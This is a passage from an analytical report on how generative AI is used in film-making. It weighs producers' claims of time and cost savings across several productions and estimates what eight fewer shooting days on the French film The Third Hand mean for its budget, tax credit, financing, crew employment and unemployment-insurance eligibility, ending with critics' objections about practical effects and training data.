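Doug Liman, the director of *The Bourne Identity*, used AI to create the actors' surroundings throughout *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, a thriller about an investigation into Craig Wright, a computer scientist who claims to have invented Bitcoin. Liman finished filming in March 2026 after 20 days on a single London soundstage, according to TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie*. The film's budget is $70 million, and its producers say it would have cost more than $300 million by conventional methods.

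TheWrap visited the set, a former car showroom that the producers had lined with grey screens and lit evenly from above. The actors wore real costumes, with prosthetic make-up for Affleck, and builders made simple stairs and platforms for them. AI is supplying the backgrounds and the lighting. The designer, Oliver Scholl, began work in October with drawings and three-dimensional models, which his team then gave to the AI as reference images. The cinematographer, Henry Braham, lit each scene in the software.

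The producers call Doug Liman's film the first "fully-generated" feature of studio quality, which is misleading for a film with a real cast in real clothes. The A.V. Club's *Reports from Doug Liman's Big Gray AI Movie Box sound bleak* makes this objection and compares the process to the LED walls that Disney already uses. The producers told TheWrap that AI would not alter the acting, but their British casting call had warned that AI might "adjust" performances, as Tangermann (2026) recalled in *Gal Godot Starring in Heavily AI-Generated Movie About the Glories of Bitcoin*. They may have changed their plans, or they may have worded the casting call that way just to keep the option open.

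The producers have published no estimate of the shooting days that a conventional version would have needed. The script has about 200 locations, from Antarctica to Las Vegas, so a crew that filmed one a day would need about 200 days. No studio would have agreed to that. Ryan Kavanaugh, one of the producers, called the conventional version "obviously unproducible", and a writer would presumably have cut most of the locations before filming.

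The $300 million figure drew a lot of scepticism. TheWrap's *Doug Liman’s AI Film Hit a Nerve in Hollywood* pointed out that the dinosaur film *Jurassic World: Rebirth* cost $180 million. If Liman's film had cost that much by conventional methods, the saving would be $110 million, less than half what the producers say. Kavanaugh declined to break down the $70 million. He attributed much of the $300 million to extra time, travel and logistics, and said of the use of AI, "It's a function of cutting time." A battle on one field involves very little travel, so most of this saving would not apply to *The Third Hand*.

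Liman's shooting pace is more relevant. If the finished film runs two hours, he shot an average of six minutes a day. Berger managed about 40 seconds a day on the tank battle in *All Quiet on the Western Front*. To film in two days what would take ten days at Berger's pace, a crew would have to average three minutes and 20 seconds a day, which is well below Liman's average. Liman's film is a thriller about a journalist, so it probably contains a lot of conversation, which is quicker to shoot. Plenty of inexpensive dramas are also filmed in about 20 days without AI. Still, his shoot suggests that Maraval's pace is achievable when the actors work on a plain stage and nobody has to reset explosives.

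Post-production involves much more work than filming. Liman planned 30 weeks of it with 55 AI artists. If all of them worked five days a week throughout, they would work 8,250 days in total, about four times the 2,000 days worked by the 100-person crew during the 20-day shoot. The real total may be lower, since some artists may join late or leave early. A conventional film with 200 locations would also have needed a long post-production, so only part of this work comes from using AI.

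Kavanaugh has an obvious interest in the figures because he co-founded Acme AI & FX, which supplied the AI and has ten more projects planned. The film was still awaiting release when Tangermann wrote about it in September. Until people can see it, nobody outside the production can judge whether 20 days and a grey room were enough.

### The dispute over *Cliff Booth*

People have been able to judge the results in David Fincher's *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* (2026), a sequel to *Once Upon a Time... in Hollywood* written by Quentin Tarantino for Netflix, with Brad Pitt as the stuntman Booth. Fincher is known for demanding dozens of takes and for inconspicuous effects, so the complaints about this film surprised many of his admirers.

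They began on 19 November, after early screenings. The film-maker and critic Patrick Tomasso wrote that he had left the cinema "completely gutted" by the most blatant use of AI he had seen in a studio film. *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026) lists the faults he described: faces changed mid-scene, objects moved implausibly, fine lines were garbled, and signs, fire and traffic looked generated. He also thought AI had replaced some actors' whole bodies. He said AI was visible even in the trailer, which shows two people riding a wagon backwards, apparently holding the reins of horses behind them.

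The website *Next Best Picture* called the AI in key moments "nothing but an eyesore", according to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations*. Viewers can spot a fault more reliably than they can identify its cause, because ordinary digital effects can also produce odd movement and strange faces. But Fincher has confirmed that he used AI, the credits list a "generative consultant", and several of the faults on Tomasso's list are typical of video generation models.

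Фильм Про's *Финчер раскрыл, как именно использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме* summarises, in Russian, Fincher's account of one use of AI. An actor often looks best in one take and says the line best in another, so Fincher used AI to combine the two and adjust the lips to match. Traditionally, the actors would be called back to record their dialogue again. They still did this for four or five days, but only about 5 per cent of the film needed it. Fincher admitted that a few shots were not yet perfect and expected to fix them.

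He defended the use of AI more generally in a Los Angeles Times interview published on the day the complaints began. He said that he was "not a Luddite", that cinema was only a hundred years old and that there was no reason to stop developing it. "Well, it exists," he said of the technology. "Should we not use it?" This argument addresses objections to any use of AI, but Tomasso mainly complained that the results looked bad. The A.V. Club replied by asking how far a director can go before the computer is making the decisions.

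Fincher's more specific defence is that AI gives him finer control, letting him correct the focus or move a hair that crosses an actor's eye. "I'm fixing things you may never be aware of," he said, as quoted in *David Fincher Considers Ending Career After Setting His Reputation on Fire* (Landymore, 2026). He is probably right that many of his corrections went unnoticed, and critics who list the visible failures cannot know how many others succeeded. But audiences judge a film by what they see, and a handful of bad shots dominated the discussion of this one.

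At a UBS investor conference on 7 December, Sarandos said that AI had made the film possible as well as cheaper, according to Bryant (2026), in *Ted Sarandos Says AI Made David Fincher’s ‘Cliff Booth’ Possible*. He also said that AI had only reduced some menial technical labour and that the creative side of the film remained entirely human. Both statements can be true if the technical work had made the film too expensive. But combining the voice from one take with the face from another involves a decision about a performance, which is hard to call menial labour even though a human director made it.

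Sarandos's claim that AI made the film possible is also difficult to test. Studios made dramas set in Hollywood, with famous stars and directors, for decades without AI. Perhaps Fincher's version needed period streets or stunts that Netflix would not otherwise have paid for. In that case, AI made this version possible, but a simpler one could have been made without it. Netflix also has a large stake in the claim, because it agreed to pay up to $600 million for InterPositive, Ben Affleck's AI company, whose tools Fincher reportedly used.

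Fincher has mostly talked about using AI in *Cliff Booth* to improve scenes that he filmed in the usual way, so the film offers little evidence about Maraval's eight days. He hopes to film faster in future by using AI to correct mistakes, so that actors need fewer takes, but he would keep the crew, sets, lighting and costumes. Welch (2026), in *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking*, quotes him as saying that people "will only have to do it 15 times", while The A.V. Club's *David Fincher says AI is great for fixing all the imperfect humans* gives the figure as 25. Even a fall from 50 takes to 15 would not make a shoot three times as fast, because the crew would still need as long to move the camera and light the set. Most directors also do far fewer takes than Fincher, so they would have less to gain.

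### Repairs, baby photographs and 3,229 attempts

AI saved effort on Albert Dupontel's black comedy *Il faut brûler Maman* (2026) without shortening the shoot. Dupontel made the film look like one continuous shot, and AI helped him join takes that older morphing software could not. When he needed baby photographs at short notice and the parents had none from the right age, his team generated some. He told AlloCiné that the work was "much faster" with AI and that AI was now hard to do without.

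Dupontel also threw away three weeks of filming and completely reworked the film. When AlloCiné asked whether AI had given him the time to do this, he said the two things were unrelated. His production depended on AI for certain shots but still spent more days filming than planned.

*The Golden Age* (2026), a French film by Bérenger Thouin, places the actress Souheila Yacoub in about thirty sequences of 20th-century archive footage. The Mill, the company that made the effects, describes the work in *Reinventing History Through Visual Effects* (2026). In some shots, artists filmed Yacoub separately and composited her into the footage. In others, they used deep learning, the type of machine learning behind generative AI, to put her face on a person in the archive. Many of those faces were tiny, grainy or moving unpredictably, and artists repaired the shot by hand whenever the software lost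 track of a face.

The production spent three days in a studio filming Yacoub as she copied the movements in the archive footage, with matching light and camera angles. That is very little time for a story that covers a century, but the crew also filmed outdoors, and Thouin and his editor had already experimented with the footage for nearly a year. The Mill doesn't claim that AI saved time. It presents AI as one tool among many, as one would expect from a company that sells its artists' skill, but its description of the repairs is specific enough to be convincing.

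*Catacombs*, a short film by Kévin Mendiboure, is at the opposite extreme. He made it alone, with 3,229 AI generations and 242 hours of work, according to *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026). He must have discarded most of the generations, because a short film has room for only a small fraction of them. He apparently filmed nothing, so he had no shooting days, but 242 hours is still about 30 eight-hour working days.

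He made about 13 generations an hour. At that pace, one person would need about 41 hours, or roughly a week, to make the 550 renders for the invented battle of 40 shots. That is worthwhile if it replaces two days with a full crew and hundreds of extras, and if the results are sharp enough for a cinema and match the rest of the battle.

### The cases side by side

| Production | What AI made | What the crew filmed | Reported time or cost | Comparison | Who gave the figure |
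|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Third Hand* | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2 shooting days for the battle | 10 days | Maraval, the film's seller |
| *House of David*, season 1 | 73 effects shots | Actors on green screen for the Goliath sequence | A couple of weeks for that sequence | 4–5 months of effects work | Runway ML case study |
| *House of David*, season 2 | Battles, crowds and scenery | Actors on location and at an LED wall | Under $5m an episode | $12–15m | Thomas, a director |
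| *The Old Stories: Moses* | Scenery, crowds and the Red Sea | Actors, up to 20 extras, partial sets | 1 week of filming | "Months" | Miami Herald, probably from Erwin |
| *El Eternauta* | A collapsing building | Not disclosed | Effects 10 times faster | Traditional effects | Sarandos, Netflix |
| *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi* | Backgrounds and lighting | Actors, costumes, props, simple stairs | 20 shooting days, $70m | $300m, no figure for days | Kavanaugh and the other producers |
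| *Cliff Booth* | Combined takes and lip movements, among other things | Actors in conventional scenes | 4–5 days of re-recording | No figure | Fincher |
| *Il faut brûler Maman* | Joins between takes, baby photographs | Nearly everything | "Much faster" | Older morphing software | Dupontel |
| *The Golden Age* | Faces in some archive shots | The actress, including 3 studio days | No saving claimed | None | The Mill |
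| *Catacombs* | Apparently every shot | Apparently nothing | 242 hours | No figure | Dean |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Nobody filmed the slower versions in the table, so their figures are all estimates, like Maraval's ten days. Kavanaugh's team at least worked out a budget for filming without AI, but has not published the calculation. A better comparison would start with a detailed schedule a producer drew up before deciding to use AI, and would include the cheaper alternatives the director was willing to accept. If Maraval's ten days came from such a schedule, they would be much stronger evidence than any of the estimates for Liman's film.

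The figures also measure different stages of the work. Erwin and Liman reported days of filming, while Sarandos and Runway ML reported effects work. Moving work from a crowded set to a small team at computers can save money even if the total hours hardly change. Counting only the days on set leaves out Liman's 30 weeks of post-production and the months Scholl spent designing before filming. *Moses* suggests that the work doesn't always expand to fill the available time, though Erwin had more editors and AI artists on the studio floor than a normal shoot would.

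Most of the people who gave figures have an interest in reporting a large saving. Runway ML sells the software, Kavanaugh and Erwin run companies that offer the service, and Sarandos was speaking to investors both times. Their figures still have some value, because they know the productions better than any outsider and some of their claims are easy to check. A false release date or number of studio days would soon be exposed, because a hundred crew members would know. Figures for the conventional version are the easiest to exaggerate without being caught.

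A less obvious bias comes from which productions report their results. Netflix announced in October that as many as 300 of its productions had used AI, according to The A.V. Club. Sarandos chose a sequence that had gone well to discuss on his earnings call. A producer who tried AI on a battle scene, disliked the results and went back to filming on location would have little reason to tell a journalist. The average saving is therefore probably smaller than the published examples suggest.

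None of these productions has released the documents that would show how much time AI saved, such as the original schedule, the daily reports from the set and a record of the hours spent on effects. Film companies rarely publish such documents, so their absence is not suspicious. But without them, outsiders cannot separate the effect of AI from that of LED walls, smaller casts and simpler staging.

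### Which cases support Maraval's ratio

*Moses* gives Maraval the most support. Erwin filmed an epic with crowds in a week, and the film came out too soon after the idea for a year of effects work to have been hidden. Liman's film gives weaker support. Its pace on a plain stage would be fast enough to film a battle in two days, but audiences have not yet seen the result. Both directors saved time by keeping the actors in a studio and adding the surroundings. If Hazanavicius did the same for much of his battle, a fall from ten days to two is quite believable.

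The second season of *House of David* shows that AI-assisted battles can satisfy a large television audience, but it is not evidence for any particular number of days. *El Eternauta* and the Goliath sequence are relevant to the work after Hazanavicius's shoot, and *Catacombs* is relevant to any shots he generated without filming. Fincher's and Dupontel's films and *The Golden Age* have almost no bearing on the ratio because none of their makers has claimed that AI replaced days of filming.

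If Hazanavicius instead filmed his actors in a real trench, with explosions and a few dozen extras, other productions give weaker support for a saving of eight days, because none of those that gave a number of shooting days worked that way. AI could still have removed the need for a large crowd and a long stretch of battlefield, but the crew would have had to deal with mud, weather and safety checks on both days. A saving of three or four days would be more plausible than eight.

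## What eight fewer shooting days mean for costs and jobs

If $c$ is the cost of a shooting day and $A$ is the added cost of AI and effects work, then a production that films for eight fewer days saves

$$S = 8c - A$$

Nobody has published figures for the savings or the effect on jobs for *The Third Hand*. French cost studies suggest the saving was probably between €0.3 million and €1 million, on a budget of €14.2 million. The effect on jobs is harder to estimate. Eight days of shooting on a large battlefield can provide about two thousand days of work, but the loss may be much smaller if the production could never have paid for those eight days.

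### What one more day costs

The formula uses the cost of one additional shooting day, which is lower than the average cost per day because a producer pays for the script, editing and music whether the battle takes two days to shoot or ten. According to CNC's *Les coûts de production*, the 219 French films that completed the agency's approval process in 2019 cost €956 million, or about €4.4 million each. The average fiction shoot that year lasted 34 days, according to CNC's *La production cinématographique en 2023* (2024). Dividing the average cost by 34 gives about €128,000 per shooting day, but that figure includes everything from book rights to the final sound mix.

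*Studio ou décors naturels* (Lasnon, Litvine and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer estimate of the cost of one more shooting day. The study, produced for Ficam, a trade body for French technical companies, models a mid-budget film that shoots for two, three or four weeks in a large Parisian apartment. On location, the third week adds about €185,000 and the fourth about €171,000, or €34,000 to €37,000 a day with five-day weeks. Wages and social charges account for 55 to 59 per cent of this, so more than half of what a producer saves by dropping a day would have gone to the crew or their social insurance.

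An extra day in a studio costs about €25,000 in the same model, but the producer must first spend at least €150,000 on building the apartment. The studio is therefore cheaper only if filming lasts more than two to three weeks. AI could change this calculation for a battle scene, because a production that generates the trench around its actors gets the cheaper studio days without building much of a set.

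All these daily figures are too low for *The Third Hand*. Lasnon and colleagues left out the actors and every cost that would be the same in a studio and on location, and the apartment in their example, unlike this film, needs no explosives. Another way to estimate the cost is from the film's budget. *Les coûts de production des films en 2012* (Beuré, Danard and colleagues, 2013), written for the CNC, breaks down the final costs of 166 French fiction films. The crew accounted for 20 per cent, social charges for 12.5 per cent and technical equipment for 8.5 per cent. Another 29.2 per cent went on sets, costumes, transport, insurance and other shooting expenses. These shares are old, though the broad pattern had changed little over the previous decade.

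Together the four items make up about 70 per cent of the cost. Suppose that half of this rises with the length of the shoot, since some expenses, such as meals, recur daily and others, such as building a set, do not. For a film costing €14.2 million, that half is just under €5 million, or about €100,000 a day if the shoot lasted 50 days. The daily cost would be about €125,000 for a 40-day shoot and €83,000 for a 60-day shoot.

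A day of shooting battle scenes may well cost more than an average day. If 250 extras cost €150 each, including social charges and meals, they add €37,500. The production also needs stunt and explosives specialists. A reasonable guess for the largest days is €150,000. A day with the leading actor in a short trench might cost only €60,000.

Some costs would not have fallen, such as an actor's fixed fee for the whole film or uniforms that the costume department had already sewn. But the two remaining days may be cheaper per day than the original ten because they need fewer extras. If the ten days would have averaged €130,000 and the two cost €100,000 each, the production saves €1.1 million before paying for AI, slightly more than the €1.04 million that the simple formula gives.

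### What the AI work adds

The cost of the AI work is even less certain. Suppose ten artists spend eight weeks on the battle, beyond the effects work a conventional version would have needed. At €400 a day each, including social charges, their 400 working days would cost €160,000. Software and computing at €40,000 would bring the total to €200,000. A battle with many rejected shots could easily cost twice as much.

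| Cost of a shooting day | Eight days | Share of the €14.2m budget | Saving if AI adds €200,000 | Saving if AI adds €400,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| €35,000 | €280,000 | 2.0% | €80,000 | A loss of €120,000 |
| €60,000 | €480,000 | 3.4% | €280,000 | €80,000 |
| €100,000 | €800,000 | 5.6% | €600,000 | €400,000 |
| €150,000 | €1,200,000 | 8.5% | €1,000,000 | €800,000 |

Eight fewer shooting days at €100,000 a day save €800,000. Subtracting the €200,000 cost of the AI leaves a saving of €600,000. The production cuts the filming of one sequence by four fifths, but this saves only about 4 per cent of the film's budget.

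The producers may never have seen this money as a surplus. They presumably decided to use AI before filming began, in which case the €14.2 million budget already reflected the saving. Making the film conventionally would then have cost about €14.8 million, and they would have had to raise the difference.

### How a French film of this size raises its money

Producers supplied 41.9 per cent of the money for French films that cost €7 million or more in 2023, according to the CNC. Broadcasters and streaming services supplied 35.1 per cent, advances from distributors and sales companies 10.7 per cent, and public aid 4.8 per cent. The rest came from foreign partners and tax-favoured investment funds. Applied to a budget of €14.2 million, those shares come to about €6 million from producers, €5 million from broadcasters and streaming services, €1.5 million in advances and €0.7 million in public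 aid. Nobody has published the actual financing plan for *The Third Hand*, which may be quite different.

The producers are risking less than their listed share. The CNC calculates that share as whatever remains after the other sources, so it must include the tax credit, which is not listed separately.

Broadcasters mostly contribute through pre-sales, in which they agree, before a film is made, to buy the right to show it. The pay channel Canal+ pre-bought 136 French films in 2023, paying an average of €1.13 million each and covering 18.6 per cent of their budgets. A sales company makes similar deals with foreign distributors, who commit based on the script, director and cast. The sales company may also pay the producers an advance and recover it from later sales.

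Once the parties have signed these contracts, a cheaper shoot does not usually change the price, because a German distributor, for example, pays based on what it expects to earn from the film in Germany. The producers therefore get most of the benefit, either through a larger margin or by risking less of their own money.

Goodfellas would benefit less directly. A sales company normally earns a commission on the rights it sells, so saving €600,000 on the shoot would not increase Goodfellas's income unless it has also invested in the film.

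### How the tax credit shrinks the saving

The French tax credit for cinema lets a producer recover part of a film's eligible spending in France. Beuré and colleagues found that between 2005 and 2012 it averaged 18.5 per cent of eligible spending, or 8.2 per cent of the total cost of the films that received it. Because the credit is a share of spending, a producer who spends less on filming also receives a smaller credit.

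If the credit rate is $r$ and all the costs are eligible, the saving becomes

$$S_{\text{after credit}} = (1 - r)(8c - A)$$

If a shooting day costs €100,000 and the AI costs €200,000, a credit rate of 18.5 per cent reduces the saving from €600,000 to €489,000. A rate of 30 per cent would reduce it to €420,000. The producers save less if the AI spending is not eligible, perhaps because much of it goes to a foreign company. They then lose credit on the full €800,000 of filming they cut and gain none on the AI, so the saving falls to €452,000 at the lower rate and €360,000 at the higher one.

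Keeping film work in France is a main purpose of the credit. In 2012, films that received it spent 5 per cent of their money abroad, compared with 41.1 per cent for those that did not, partly because films with foreign settings have less reason to apply. Still, the credit links public money to work in France. If a production uses AI to hire fewer people and spend less, the state therefore pays less too, without any special rule for AI.

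### Whether AI makes films "more profitable"

Maraval's claim that AI could make films more profitable is plausible because French films make so little profit on average. Torregano (2026) reported in *The CNC shows that the French film industry knows how to share* that the CNC studied 1,823 French films released between 2012 and 2021 and projected that they would have a combined surplus of €289 million by the end of 2024. According to Filmpeople, a film-industry news digest, the surplus averages €158,000 per film, and 37 per cent of the films made a profit. Torregano stressed that the surplus depends heavily on public aid and on money that films raise in advance.

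*The Third Hand* costs more than three times as much as the average French film of 2019. If its surplus were larger in the same proportion, it would be about €510,000. Saving €360,000 to €490,000 after the tax credit would increase that surplus substantially, and the upper figure would nearly double it. So a 3 per cent cut in costs can raise profit considerably, provided the film earns just as much.

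That condition may not hold. If distributors, festivals or audiences avoid the film because of the AI, losing less than half a million euros in income would wipe out the gain. The producers might also spend the saving on a larger battle or an extra week with the actors instead of keeping it as profit.

The advantage could also fade as more producers adopt the same methods. A broadcaster that knows battles have become cheaper to film can offer less for the next war film, and a rival producer can accept. In most industries, buyers eventually get much of the saving when costs fall. Film producers might keep more of it than most, because a broadcaster pays for a particular director and cast that no rival can supply. But investors who expect to keep all of it are probably too optimistic.

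Profit-seeking investors provide only part of the money for European films. Direct public aid supplied 26 per cent of the financing for European fiction films released in cinemas in 2023, and production incentives such as tax credits supplied another 21 per cent, according to the Council of Europe's *Fiction film financing in Europe* (2026). If *The Third Hand* reaches profit sooner, the CNC may recover its advance sooner too.

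### Who would have worked on the other eight days

Camera crews, electricians, grips (who move and mount the camera), assistant directors and drivers work on almost any shoot. A battle scene also needs explosives specialists, armourers, stunt performers, medics, people to repair the trenches between takes, and far more costume and make-up staff. It also needs extras, who outnumber everyone else, and sometimes horses and their handlers.

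The figures below are invented. The conventional version has 250 extras on five of its ten shooting days. The AI version uses 30 extras for one day and needs 400 additional days of effects work, as in the cost example.

| Group | Ten-day battle | Two-day battle with AI | Change in working days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crew | 90 people × 10 days = 900 | 80 × 2 = 160 | −740 |
| Stunt performers | 15 × 10 = 150 | 10 × 2 = 20 | −130 |
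| Extras | 250 × 5 = 1,250 | 30 × 1 = 30 | −1,220 |
| Additional effects artists | 0 | 10 × 40 = 400 | +400 |
| Total | 2,300 | 610 | −1,690 |

The people on set lose 2,090 working days, and extras account for 58 per cent of them. But each extra loses only a few days, while each crew member loses eight. Crew wages are also higher, so the crew probably loses more money overall.

"Lost" here means work that the production never offered. If the producers planned a two-day battle from the start, they did not have to dismiss anyone, and some of the people they would have hired may have found other jobs in June and July. Finding other work would have been harder than the year before, because France approved 290 films in 2025, down 6 per cent (Leffler, 2026, *French co-productions rise to highest level in a decade*).

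The eight days saved on the battle equal about 0.13 per cent of the 6,377 shooting days that the CNC counted for French fiction films in 2023. If all 191 of those films had cut their schedules by a tenth, the industry would have lost about 640 shooting days, as many as in 19 average shoots. The number of approved films happened to fall by 19 between 2024 and 2025, according to Cineuropa's *La Francia ha prodotto 290 lungometraggi nel 2025*.

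### What eight days count for in the unemployment scheme

French performers and film technicians usually work on a series of short contracts. A special part of the unemployment insurance system supports these workers, called *intermittents du spectacle*, between jobs. To qualify, they must work 507 hours in 12 months, according to *Allocataires après un CDD d'intermittent du spectacle* (2026), a fact sheet from Unédic, which manages French unemployment insurance. They can then receive benefits for up to 12 months. To continue receiving them after that, they must have worked enough to qualify again.

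The daily benefit is a fixed amount plus a sum based on their previous pay and hours, and averages €57 after deductions. They receive it only for days they do not work. At the end of 2024, 138,000 people were in the scheme. In an average month 82 per cent of them worked, so for most of them the benefit covers the time between jobs.

Eight days of eight hours are 64 hours, or about an eighth of the threshold. If the crew worked ten-hour days, the total would be 80 hours, nearly a sixth. How much this matters depends on the rest of the person's year. A camera assistant with 700 hours loses eight days' pay, part of which the benefit replaces. An electrician with 540 hours would drop to 476 and might no longer qualify for the benefit. It averages €1,150 a month, so losing it for a year could cost the electrician up to €13,800. At a daily wage of €250, the eight days would have paid €2,000.

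Many workers are already below the threshold. France Travail's *L'emploi intermittent dans le spectacle au cours de l'année 2024* (2025) counts 305,000 intermittent employees, who worked 129 million hours that year, or about 423 hours each. This average is a poor guide to a typical film technician's hours, because it includes musicians and stage actors, and a third of the 305,000 had only one or two contracts. But it suggests that many people have no hours to spare. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government called the threshold demanding and noted that newcomers often need other income while they try to reach it.

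The scheme also bears part of the cost of a shorter shoot. If all the crew in the example qualified for benefit and found no other work, 740 lost days at €57 would cost it about €42,000. This is a rough upper figure, because the real calculation adjusts the number of paid days to the hours worked. The scheme would also lose contributions on the crew's wages, but gain some on the effects artists' wages.

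### What the unions have fought over

French unions spent early 2026 defending this threshold. In February, MEDEF, the main employers' federation, proposed raising it to 557 hours, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. SUD Culture (2026), a union for cultural workers, demanded a cut to 419 hours, which it said was the average that intermittent workers actually reach. Unemployment insurance talks ended on 25 February without a cut to intermittent workers' rights. The CGT, a union confederation, called this a victory and credited the mobilisation of performers and technicians (*Assurance chômage*, 2026).

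The CGT did not mention AI in that statement, and the campaign is not a protest against films like *The Third Hand*. But the two issues are connected, because every increase in the threshold makes a lost week of filming more serious for people just above it. With a threshold of 557 hours, the electrician with 540 would not have qualified even with all eight days on the battlefield, and someone with 600 would have qualified only with them. At the 419 hours that SUD Culture wants, neither would lose their rights because the battle shoot was shortened.

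### If nobody could have paid for ten days

If the producers could never have paid for ten days of shooting, as Maraval's defence of AI implies, the 2,300 working days in the example would not have existed without AI either. It would be fairer to compare the AI version with the battle they would have filmed without it.

Suppose the version without AI had been a smaller attack, filmed over four days with 90 crew and ten stunt performers each day, plus 100 extras on two of the days. It would have provided 600 working days, close to the 610 in the AI version. It would have cost €440,000, at €110,000 a day, compared with €400,000 for the AI version, which needs two days at €100,000 each and €200,000 of added work. In that case, using AI gives the audience a much larger battle with little change in cost or employment.

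But the work goes to different people. Those on set lose 390 working days, while effects artists gain 400. Few explosives specialists or costume assistants can move to an effects company at short notice, and extras can't count on doing so. Effects artists can belong to the same unemployment scheme, since Unédic includes visual effects and animation among its technical trades, so some of their hours still count towards the 507 needed to qualify for benefits.

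Some of the new work may also leave France, since effects artists, unlike the crew for a trench in a French field, can work almost anywhere. According to the CNC, 35 of the 200 French films with digital effects in 2023 had the work done abroad, mostly in Belgium. That was 17.5 per cent, up from 12.6 per cent a year earlier. The tax credit encourages producers to choose a French company but doesn't oblige them to.

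The case for AI is strongest if *The Third Hand* could not have been made without it, because the eight lost shooting days would then have to be weighed against all the days of work the film provided. Money for French cinema is tighter than it was. Canal+ has sharply reduced its commitments, and the streaming services have not made up the difference, according to Cineuropa. An official assessment of film aid published by Vie publique also describes private funding as shrinking and cinema as relying more on public money.

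A gap of €600,000 could stop a film whose producers have no one left to ask for money. It seems less likely to have stopped this one, which had a famous director, a star, Studiocanal and a CNC advance. The producers could have scaled down the battle or looked for another 4 per cent of the budget. A film with a smaller battle is therefore a more believable alternative than no film at all. Compared with that alternative, using AI moves work from one group of people to another without greatly changing the total.

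### Whose choice it was

When asked about jobs, Maraval said that the choice was the director's. In ordinary French practice, a director shares such decisions with several other people. Lasnon and colleagues describe a similar choice, between a studio and a real location. The production manager breaks the script down into sets and scenes, and the set designer, the director and the assistant director give their opinions. The production manager then compares the costs, checks whether the plan fits the budget, and settles the matter with the producer. Lasnon and colleagues call this a three-way decision between the artistic team, the executive producer and the production manager.

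By that account, a director can ask for AI or refuse it, but does not normally set the number of shooting days alone. A director who wants ten days to film a battle needs a producer willing to pay for them. The producer also employs the crew and usually has to cover the cost if filming runs over.

However, Hazanavicius also helps run the company that produces the film. Cineuropa's company profile *Les Compagnons du Cinéma* lists him as one of its three general managers, with Florence Gastaud and Riad Sattouf. Maraval's answer is therefore more accurate than it first appears, since Hazanavicius probably had more say over the schedule than most directors do. But his role also makes the decision harder to treat as purely artistic, because a manager of the company has a reason to care about its costs. His partners and the film's financiers may still have greatly influenced the outcome.

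Maraval may have had no say in the decision to use AI, since Goodfellas seems to have joined the film late. Knowing who made that decision would not show whether the people who might have worked the other eight days lost anything.

His answer is also hard to reconcile with his view that the market more or less forces film-makers to look to new technology. If a director can freely choose between two days and ten, the director bears much of the responsibility for the lost work. If the available money allows only two, the broadcasters, distributors and investors who set that limit share the responsibility, as do the sales companies that bring them the film. The two claims are compatible only if his options were a battle scene made with AI and a smaller one made without it.

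Producers have always shortened shoots by cutting scenes, combining locations and replacing distant crowds with digital ones, and few people think they owe a crew more filming than the story needs. A producer could reasonably say that AI is one more way to shorten a shoot. The case for asking about jobs is stronger when a film receives public money, because France supports its cinema partly to keep skilled people at work between films. The tax credit falls automatically when a production spends less in France, but an advance on receipts does not, so the CNC would have to decide whether the number of people a film employs should affect how much it lends.

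## Objections and defences from critics, film-makers and audiences

Even people who are not troubled by the lost work have other reasons to object to an AI battle. Some prefer scenes filmed by a crew. Others object to how software companies obtained their training material, or doubt that a director who uses AI once will stop there. The public has not yet seen the battle in *The Third Hand*, so all of these arguments concern the method.

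### Cheap effects and expensive battles

In his AV Club article on the film, Dennis Perkins recalled David Cronenberg's *Videodrome* (1983), in which a hand plunges a video cassette into a man's abdomen. Perkins wrote that Cronenberg did this on a tiny budget and without AI, so "perhaps there's some value in practical filmmaking still". A crew creates practical effects physically in front of the camera.

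The example fits the hero's grafted hand better than the disputed battle scene. Maraval said that AI shortened the battle, and nobody has said that it created the hand. A make-up artist can build a false abdomen in a workshop, but skill alone doesn't make it cheap to film a field full of soldiers. The cheap practical alternative is to show a few men in the smoke and leave the rest of the attack to the soundtrack, which would probably work less well in a silent film.

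Perkins's suggestion that a shortage of money can make directors more inventive is harder to dismiss, as Hazanavicius showed with the handmade effects in *Final Cut*. Euronews' *Tom Cruise affirme que l'IA ne tuera pas le cinéma* (2026) quoted Cruise as saying that people want what is real. This is plainly true of stunts, because much of the pleasure is in knowing that someone did them, but less clearly true of soldiers in the distance, whom audiences have accepted in digital form for many years.

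Mathieu Kassovitz, the director of *La Haine* (1995) and an enthusiast for AI, says he has lost some of his love of cinema because of visual effects. "I no longer know what I'm looking at," he told Pennington (2026), in *Mathieu Kassovitz tells filmmakers*. He was complaining about digital effects in general, so his complaint would apply as much to the battle in *See You Up There* as to one made with AI.

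Maraval defended the use of AI by saying it widens what a director can imagine and afford. He gave no example from *The Third Hand*, but Kassovitz has given a detailed one from *The Big War*, his adaptation of a 1945 French comic about animals under the Nazi occupation. Effects companies quoted him $50 million to $60 million. He says AI has cut the film's budget by almost two thirds, which would bring it to around $20 million if those quotes were the starting point.

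AI also changed where Kassovitz could put the camera. His rabbit characters are 70 cm tall, and from 1.2 metres away a 35 mm lens shows their feet touching the ground. He used to avoid showing that contact because it makes a conventional effects shot far more expensive. He says he can now stage all 760 shots differently. A director filming a trench might gain similar freedom to point the camera along the whole front. But AI probably widened Hazanavicius's choices less, because he could have filmed soldiers, whereas nobody can film realistic rabbits at war. Kassovitz was still preparing his film in May, and audiences cannot yet judge whether the method works.

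Steven Soderbergh defends his use of about ten minutes of AI-generated material in a documentary about John Lennon because he thinks it made the film better. According to Фильм Про, he argues that the discussion would have been quite different if he had spent two years and $2.5 million creating the same images with traditional effects. He is probably right, but pointing to the result only answers people who think AI images look bad, not those who object to how companies made the software.

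### The films that trained the software

Generative AI companies mostly use protected works without asking or paying their authors, according to Loupia's *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?* (2026). The French Sénat's *L'intelligence artificielle et la création* (2025) describes this as something like an existential threat, because software trained on these works competes directly with them.

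A model that can generate a convincing infantry attack has presumably learned from earlier war films, perhaps including *All Quiet on the Western Front*. The crews of those films dug the trenches and aged the uniforms. A production that uses the model benefits from their work without paying for it, then competes with their next film for the same audience.

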